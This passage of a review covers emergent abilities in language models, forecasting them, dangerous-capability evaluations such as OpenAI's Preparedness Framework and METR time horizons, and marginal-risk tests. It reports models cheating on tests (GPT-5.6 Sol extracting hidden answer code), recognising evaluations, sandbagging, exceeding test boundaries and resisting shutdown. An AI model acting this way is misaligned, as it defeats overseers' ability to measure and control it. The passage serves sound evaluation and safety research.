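Zhao and colleagues mainly studied the role of chance in training. A number called a seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Studies of scale usually plot a single training run at each size because large runs are expensive. The team instead trained very small models to add, using 200 seeds at each size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models succeeded and others failed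 badly, with few in between.

The first successes appeared abruptly at a minimum model size, when most models of that size still failed the task. The share that succeeded then rose gradually as the models grew. Plotting the results for one random seed across sizes could show a steady climb or a sudden leap, depending on the seed. The models that succeeded and those that failed remained distinct groups under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring had not created the split. An individual model's leap can therefore be real, though the size at which it happens is partly a matter of luck.

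This result fits both sides of the argument better than either side's theory does. But it comes from toy models and partly reset ones, and nobody has trained a frontier model hundreds of times to see how often it gains a given skill.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the finding from model size to training time. It followed Pythia, a set of open language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. Abilities appeared sharply when a model learned the attention patterns that the task needs, and the point in training at which this happened varied at random. Attention is how a transformer, the standard design for language models, weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one.

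### Looking for the cause inside the model

If researchers can find a mechanism that forms at the same time as a jump in capability, the jump is unlikely to be an effect of scoring alone. The best-known case is the induction head, a pair of attention components that work together to let a model continue a pattern. After A has been followed by B in the text, the model predicts B the next time A appears. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed at the same time. Before the change, earlier text in the prompt reduced the model's loss by less than 0.15. Afterwards, it reduced the loss by about 0.4 at every model size. Loss is a continuous measure, so the objection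 to all-or-nothing scores does not apply.

Some tasks also require a transformer to have a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without enough layers, and presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result shows that a real threshold can exist, which Schaeffer and colleagues had not denied, but it doesn't show whether writing software or planning an attack has one.

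Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for jumps in a model with only 3.6 million weights, about one fifty-thousandth of GPT-3's. They trained it on Shakespeare one character at a time and tracked the length of its words, the variety of its vocabulary and the number of words it spelled correctly. Early in training, its output changed abruptly from fragments to coherent words, although the loss curve showed no break. Hong and Hong argue that the mirage objection doesn't apply because their measures are continuous. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so the p-to-the-power-L problem still applies to that measure. The study used one tiny model and one text, so it is weak evidence about large models.

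### What the word "emergence" asks for

Physicists would not decide whether a capability is emergent by looking for a sudden jump. In *Emergence* (2025), McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that a whole system has and its parts lack, such as the wetness of water, which a single molecule does not have. Emergence often comes with a discontinuity, but according to McKenzie nobody has established that a discontinuity is either necessary or sufficient for emergence. In 2025, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell similarly criticized research on language models, arguing that a jump in a score is not enough to call a capability emergent. They think emergence should also involve a simpler, higher-level description that can replace the underlying detail.

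By that standard, most of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks do not yet qualify for the label, because nobody has described what changed inside the models. The induction head comes closer, because "copy what came next last time" summarises the behaviour of many weights. The stricter definition is also useful in practice, because a researcher who knows which mechanism an ability depends on could look for its parts in a model that still fails the test.

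### Size is no longer the only axis

Nearly all of this work concerns pre-training, where a model improves because it is larger or trained on more data. Developers can now also make a model more capable through reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. They can also let it reason for longer, so that the same weights solve harder problems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, has a separate section on these reasoning models.

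Tools also improve performance. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, defines its subject as a language model plus a harness, another name for scaffolding. It describes a shift from learning during training towards learning while the system is in use. A graph of score against model size does not account for teamwork between agents, such as those behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

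These methods make forecasts based on a model's size or loss less reliable. Du and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to follow instructions can raise its scores on MMLU and on word problems, two of the tests for which they had found a threshold. In the retry calculation above, a second attempt at each step also made success far more likely with no change to the model. A better harness can therefore cause a sudden jump in capability.

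The model size at which an ability appears also falls over time. Wei and colleagues report that training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only those with about 68 billion weights or more. Another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. A developer who decides that only very large models need testing for some ability may be right for only a few months.

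### How much warning there would be

Both sides agree that larger models can do things smaller ones could not. GPT-3, for example, could add three-digit numbers regardless of how researchers plotted the results. The important question for safety is whether people could have predicted these abilities, because defenders need time to prepare. Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that risks such as inadvertent deception and harmful content might emerge in the same way as abilities.

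Snell and colleagues tried to measure how much notice is possible. They asked whether someone who has only models that fail a task can predict when a later model will succeed. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at an earlier stage than models that see only a few examples in a prompt, and the more examples the researchers use in fine-tuning, the earlier success comes. The team represents the score by a line that is flat and then rises:

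score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, D, and fit a curve for how E moves:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Researchers then extend the curve back to the few examples in a prompt to predict when an ordinary model will start to succeed.

Researchers tried this method on four established tests, using the smallest of three sizes of an open model, OpenLLaMA, to make predictions and the two larger sizes to check them. On all four, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. For MMLU, the method worked with models that had used 4.3 times less computing than the first model to succeed. The factor was 3.9 for mathematical word problems, but only about two for tests of grammar and common sense. If the computing used for the largest models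 quadrupled every year, the better results would give about a year's warning and the poorer ones about six months. A company that made its next model ten times larger in one step would go beyond the range of all four predictions.

Forecasting is much easier once a model has begun to succeed. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted such results from models that used a thousandth of the computing. There is little evidence that forecasting works for harder tasks that models still fail. The team applied their method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, succeeded 0.16% of the time. They predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion), but had no model of that size to test the prediction. They also doubt that fine-tuning will work as well for agents, which must combine many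 skills.

Developers could get more warning of new capabilities from the tests they already run. They could record how much of a task a model completes, not only whether it finishes, and use enough questions to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. Repeating small training runs with different random seeds would show whether a failure was typical or due to chance. None of these methods, including fine-tuning, gives warning of an ability that nobody thought to test.

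## How is a claim that a model has a dangerous new capability tested?

To test for a dangerous ability, developers must first decide what would count as having it. They can't let a model take part in a real attack, so they test it on a safer task that stands in for the dangerous one. The results of these tests, called evaluations, never fully show whether the model has the dangerous ability.

### One assessment from start to finish

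OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's whole procedure for testing and handling dangerous capabilities. One of its capability thresholds concerns biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools of 2021 did.

This definition contains most of a threat model, since it names a novice as the actor and an attack with a known weapon as the harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI adds the steps, dividing the work into five stages from having the idea to releasing the biological agent. For each stage, the testers need a proxy, a harmless task that should show whether the model could help with the harmful one. For example, they can ask the model how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, or test whether an AI agent can order materials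 online.

The testers then try to get the best performance they can from the model, a step called elicitation. OpenAI uses the model's strongest settings, its best scaffolding, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. A refusal would hide whether the model could have done the task, and attackers may find a way to get around refusals. If the company plans to publish the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model, because anyone who downloads it could do the same.

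A model's score has to be compared with a baseline. If novices with a search engine can solve 60% of the problems, a model that solves 65% adds little, however hard the problems look. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, which excludes all later AI, so a model can cross the threshold even if an older chatbot already offers much the same help.

Finally, someone must decide whether the test results show a dangerous capability. OpenAI puts every model that the framework covers through automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations" and which are fast enough to keep up with frequent releases. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that the company chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the capability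 threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts, to check whether the automated scores can be trusted. Its decision is a judgement, because it also weighs how good the tests were, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

### What the different tests can show

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. It is the cheapest kind of test and the easiest to repeat on the next model. A high score shows that a model can answer clearly stated questions, but a real project also requires working out which questions to ask and acting on the answers, which the benchmark doesn't test.

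Simulated environments come closer to real work. Testers give an agent tools and a goal in a closed setting, such as a mock company network for practising cyberattacks, and see how far it gets. Success shows that the agent can complete a whole chain of steps and recover from its mistakes. If nobody is defending the network, though, success doesn't show that the agent would get past active defenders. The setting may also fail to contain the agent. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models' activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners.

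Both these methods leave out the human attacker, who is part of many threat models. In a randomised uplift trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without a model, then compare their results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled, or more desperate, than those who don't.

Such trials can contradict what users believe. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran one on ordinary programming (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI tools. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, but the gap between impression and measurement is a good reason to distrust users' reports.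 In May, METR (2026) raised this problem, among others, when it judged that a survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Trials are slow, so a newer model may be released before the results are published. The volunteers also lack the motives and the months of free time that a real attacker might have.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to do something dangerous using any method they can think of, so they can find abilities that nobody had written a test for. One success proves that the model can do it, but not that it would do it often. If the specialists fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have missed the right approach.

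### The length of task an agent can finish

Scores on most tests have no obvious meaning outside the test. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that does in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it would succeed half the time. The curve that gives this figure has the same form as the formula from educational testing for ability and difficulty:

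P = σ(β(log h − log t))

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the agent's horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained, can be marked by a computer, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR timed were new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a freelancer on the first day than to those of a colleague who knows the project. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of marking it automatically.

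In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that broke HAWK, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The newsletter Every pointed out that at 80% reliability the model's horizon was only a little over three hours.

METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went worse, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

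| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating is counted. Counting it as failure seems right if the question is whether the agent can do the job. But an agent that finds a hidden answer has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, which is relevant to assessing the risk of cyberattacks or loss of control.

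### Leaked and worn-out tests

Benchmarks lose value when their questions, or discussions of them, end up in a model's training data, because a high score may then reflect memorization. Benchmarks also lose value through saturation, when the best models score about as high as possible and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

Developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to compare coding models. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the marking tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so a result near the top could be too high or too low. Because of the second fault, even a perfect model would score below 100%, and the scores alone don't show how far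 below.

Replacing a test that has become too easy for models may not help for long. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR's progress report for February 2026 already called the new set "nearly saturated". Only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Long tasks are expensive to add because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

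### Tests that miss what a model can do

Weak elicitation causes the opposite error by making the score too low. In the AES project described earlier, a tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure, even though the model later found an attack.

Testers often have little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, after testing OpenAI's o3 in 2025, expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores. Even more time could not fully settle what a model can do, because users keep inventing prompts and tools after a release. METR (2024) warned in its guidelines that it is hard to put an upper limit on what those might achieve. OpenAI's framework accordingly treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", which means that a model's success in a test establishes more than its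 failure does.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Models had to say which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Models recognised tests of agents more reliably than tests of chatbots. The experiment asked the models outright, so it doesn't show how often they would notice a test unprompted, or whether they would behave differently if they did.

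Later models sometimes notice without prompting that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment in June 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. It concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

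A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, testers can either find a way to elicit the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper limit on what it could have scored. Fine-tuning may help elicit that ability, because it rewards the model for doing the task well. Testers can also look for signs of sandbagging in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this works only if that reasoning is honest. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, since a model penalised for stating a bad intention may learn to leave it out.

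METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because the company had noticed and reported it. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour in a test is therefore ambiguous, and testers need other evidence to interpret it, such as records of the model's behaviour during training.

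### What a run of failures proves

Even a well-designed test of a model that tries its best can leave a lot of doubt. If the model's true success rate is p, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not excluded at 95% confidence |
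|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten failures in a row don't rule out a capability, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail every attempt in about one in 18 tests of ten attempts each. Even a 3% success rate may be a concern. If failed attempts have no consequences for an attacker, and he can tell when one has worked, a hundred attempts at 3% each give him a 95% chance of at least one success.

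Repeating the same task helps less than the table suggests. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. A hundred failures on one task could therefore mean only that the testers had picked a task the model always fails. If a model failed six times on each of METR's five longest tasks, it would have 30 failures, but on only five separate tasks. Even if those five were a fair sample, the model might still be able to do up to 45% of such tasks.

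This arithmetic is why developers now often say that their tests "could not rule out" a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. None of the companies had to show that a novice could succeed with a model's help. A company can reasonably act before it has proof, because unnecessary safeguards cost money and hinder some legitimate biologists, whereas a missing safeguard could contribute to many deaths.

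The objection to this standard is that every model meets it. No finite number of tests brings the last column of the table to zero, so a company can always say that it could not rule out a dangerous capability. It can say this to sound responsible or to make its product sound powerful, even if its tests found nothing.

The objection holds when a company says only that it could not rule out a capability, because readers then learn about the limits of its tests but very little about the model. A developer can fix this by stating before testing which tasks it will use, what success rate would worry it and how many failures would satisfy it. OpenAI's indicative thresholds do some of this, because its panel may conclude from low scores that a model is below the threshold and needs no further study. Testers can also use other evidence to conclude that a model lacks a capability. METR could not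 measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, but still judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgement would be harder for outsiders to check than a count of failures.

### Who does the testing

Developers know their own models best but benefit from a reassuring result, so they bring in outside testers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given early versions of o3 to outside assessors. It listed its partners in such work as the American and British governments' AI institutes and three private groups: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

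*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get little access, information and time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it was published. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the exercise as formal oversight.

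Outsiders also used to test often only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught an incident like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model alone can examine. For its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received companies' most capable internal models and information about how the companies used and monitored them, whether or not a release was due.

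In September 2026, leading companies promised to go further and give outside evaluators access like that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for models that try to subvert controls, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
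- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that these arrangements fall well short of an employee's access. Transluce takes no payment and can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, may ask it to redact private information, and does not let it publish results about models that are only in internal use. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

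Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

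The first round concentrates on safeguards and on whether models follow their developers' intentions, so it will not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But if Apollo finds that OpenAI's models can hide their reasoning, a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities will be harder to believe.

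## When does a new capability create a new risk rather than enlarge an old one?

People who agree that a model can do something dangerous may still disagree about whether the risk is new. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have proposed several tests. These compare the model with different baselines, so a risk can count as new under one test and as an enlarged old risk under another.

### Marginal risk

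The best-known test comes from a debate about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Critics had warned that these models could help people to commit fraud, hack computers or make biological weapons. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that such warnings should focus on marginal risk, the risk that the models add to what people could already do. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

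1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what the models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The team applied these steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and an earlier Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. Open image models made the problem worse because someone can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share it with people who have no technical skill. Many of these models can run on a phone, so stopping their spread is not generally feasible. The team found clear evidence of added harm but thought the authorities could still crack down on the distribution of the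 fine-tuned models and the images.

The result was different for software that searches for security flaws. Attackers and defenders had used automated tools for years, and as of early 2024 the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating the search with open models. The team also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have since become much better at finding flaws, so using the method today would require new evidence.

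Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against their six steps. The analyses of phishing, cyberattack, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk. On their own, they did not show that open models had increased the danger, though they were not necessarily wrong. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

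The idea soon spread beyond open models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked for expert advice on generative AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that policymakers "center their calculus around" marginal risk, which it defined as risk beyond the levels society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. This definition concerns the amount of risk, so a risk can meet it without being a new kind of risk.

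### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a test with a narrower purpose, which is to decide which capabilities the company should track most closely. OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
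- **Severe:** the harm could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not bring about the outcome without frontier AI, using the tools and resources of, for example, 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

OpenAI calls an outcome "net new" if people could not previously achieve it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A deliberate epidemic started by one untrained person would therefore be net new, even if a government could have started the same epidemic decades ago.

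OpenAI partly based its criteria on Meta's, but Meta worded its test more narrowly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. A model reaches the "critical" level only if the threat could not happen without that particular model. On a strict reading, two equally helpful models would both fall below that level, because neither would be necessary. It is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

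OpenAI also sets two thresholds for the capabilities it tracks. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases "existing risk vectors", which are known paths to severe harm. It reaches the Critical threshold if there is a real chance that it would open a "qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a path to severe harm with no close precedent. A High model must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A net new risk can therefore still count as an enlargement of an old one, for instance when novices gain access to a known weapon.

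In biology, a model counts as Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. It also counts as Critical if it can make a biological threat, even a known one, from start to finish without human intervention, which would be unprecedented.

In cybersecurity, the difference between High and Critical looks more like one of degree. A model is High if it automates the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws, and Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. People already find such flaws, so the case for calling this capability "qualitatively new" rests on how many systems are exposed and how little human work an attack needs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach this level.

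These definitions may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after the Hugging Face breach.

### The NIST and IBM labels

The standards agency NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI covers risks that are "unique to or exacerbated by" the technology. The "or" lets an organisation work through the list without deciding whether a chatbot's confident falsehoods are a new problem or an old one made worse. That is sensible in a guide to managing risks, since the organisation has to deal with the falsehoods either way, but the wording doesn't establish which risks are new.

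IBM's *AI risk atlas*, a public catalogue, tags each risk as traditional, amplified by generative AI, or new and specific to it. In the February 2025 version, nine of the 52 risks are traditional, 26 are amplified and 17 are new. The atlas classes data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material used to train a model, as traditional. It classes bias in the training data as amplified, and prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the instructions a model receives, as new.

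The atlas lists the spread of disinformation as new, although propaganda is centuries old. The tag makes sense because IBM compares generative AI with earlier kinds of AI, not with a world without AI. A model that scores loan applications, for example, cannot write propaganda.

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software IBM had already built to measure problems such as unfairness in older models did not at first cover the risks specific to generative ones. A business can therefore read a "new" tag as a warning that its existing tools may not be enough. The meaning of the tag also changes with the technology. In IBM's slides *Agentic AI*, "new" refers to risks intrinsic to agents and "amplified" to known risks that agents intensify, so a problem that was new with chatbots could be classed as amplified with agents.

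### The same case under each test

An invented example shows how much the tests disagree. Suppose that 20 capable groups want to carry out a certain kind of attack, and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding in any year:

20 × 0.01 = 0.2 expected attacks a year

That is about one attack every five years. A new model then makes the attack possible for 2,000 less skilled groups that had no chance before. Each of them succeeds with a probability of 0.2% a year:

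2,000 × 0.002 = 4 expected attacks a year

Each attack does the same harm as before, and each newcomer is a fifth as likely to succeed as one of the original groups. But together the newcomers carry out twenty times as many attacks as the original groups. If all the groups act independently, the chance of a year without an attack falls from about 82% to 1.5%.

If each attack is severe enough for OpenAI's framework to apply, the tests give these results:

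| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | A large increase | The model adds 4 expected attacks a year |
| OpenAI's "net new" | New | These groups could not do it before, and nobody could at this scale |
| OpenAI's two thresholds | High, not Critical | The attack follows a known path |
| NIST's phrase | Included | The model makes the risk worse, whether or not the risk is unique |
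| IBM's tags | Probably new | The atlas tags "dangerous use" as specific to generative AI |

These results do not contradict each other, because the tests measure different things. But an increase in an old risk can make an old safeguard fail, so more of the same response may not be enough. A country that can recover from one such attack every five years may be unable to recover from four a year, because each new attack would arrive before the repairs were finished. Kapoor and colleagues raise this concern about images of child sexual abuse, an old crime that AI could increase so much that it overwhelms the police.

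### A baseline that moves

The result of a comparison can depend as much on the baseline as on the model. Williams and colleagues list several baselines a company might use: human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Developers do not always specify which they mean. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline included existing AI.

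Suppose the 2,000 groups in the invented example gain the ability gradually, over ten successive models. Each model makes the attack possible for 200 more groups, which adds 0.4 expected attacks a year.

| Release | Expected attacks before | Expected attacks after | Increase over the previous level | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.2 | 0.6 | 200% | 3 times |
| 2nd | 0.6 | 1.0 | 67% | 5 times |
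| 5th | 1.8 | 2.2 | 22% | 11 times |
| 10th | 3.8 | 4.2 | 11% | 21 times |

The tenth developer can truthfully report that its model raises the existing risk by only 11%, although the risk is now 21 times what it was before AI.

Absolute figures would make the reports more informative. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. In the invented example, readers would see that the tenth release added as many attacks as the first. The total would still grow, though, because a company that accepts any increase below 0.5 would approve all ten releases.

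The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this gradual growth "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Open models make the problem harder to reverse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can withdraw a closed model quickly, but nobody can effectively withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Those weights remain part of the baseline for every later release.

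European transport regulation also uses a relative standard, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. If each generation of trains is safer than the last, that standard becomes stricter over time. With AI, a relative standard can become looser, because each more dangerous model raises the level of risk allowed for the next. Aviation instead has an absolute limit for its worst failures. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

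A fixed baseline prevents risk creep but has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company with a fixed standard may hold back while less careful rivals release equivalent models. OpenAI's framework therefore combines the two approaches. Its definition of "net new" uses 2021 as an example, but a separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

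Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge how much risk their models add to what rivals' models already pose. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively crossed a capability threshold, and it would know far less about a rival's model. A second company with weaker safeguards can also add to the danger, even if the first company's model is just as capable. Some harms grow with the number of users, and an attacker may be able to combine two models with different strengths. They add that an aviation company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

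Even an accurate marginal figure can be misleading if the total is very high. In a discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagines three AI developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

Without the third developer, the total risk would still be 96%, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points. Each of the three could describe its own contribution as small. Marginal risk measures how much one company's decision would change the outcome, not whether the total risk is acceptable.

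### Risks that nobody can measure yet

The Frontier Model Forum lists four features of the risks that most need a company safety framework: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and speed or irreversibility. These correspond closely to four of OpenAI's criteria, but none corresponds to OpenAI's criterion that a risk be "measurable".

OpenAI has a good reason to require that a risk be measurable. A rule that requires safeguards above a certain level of ability is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached that level. But the criterion can exclude a danger because people don't understand the danger well enough to measure it. OpenAI puts some capabilities that don't meet its criteria in a separate group for further research, including a model's ability to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown, and its ability to sandbag, or deliberately underperform,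 on tests. Sandbagging is especially hard to measure because it distorts the test results.

OpenAI says it will develop threat models and tests for the capabilities in this group and could later move them to the tracked list. Some of them already affect the safeguards that a High or Critical model needs. A capability may be missing from the tracked list only because no good test exists, so its absence is not evidence that its risk is old or small.

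A capability can also fail one of the other criteria. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it judged that the risks did not fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, noting that the first version had set a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI's reason concerned the severity of the harm, so the decision did not settle whether such persuasive power would be new.

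### When the baseline is zero

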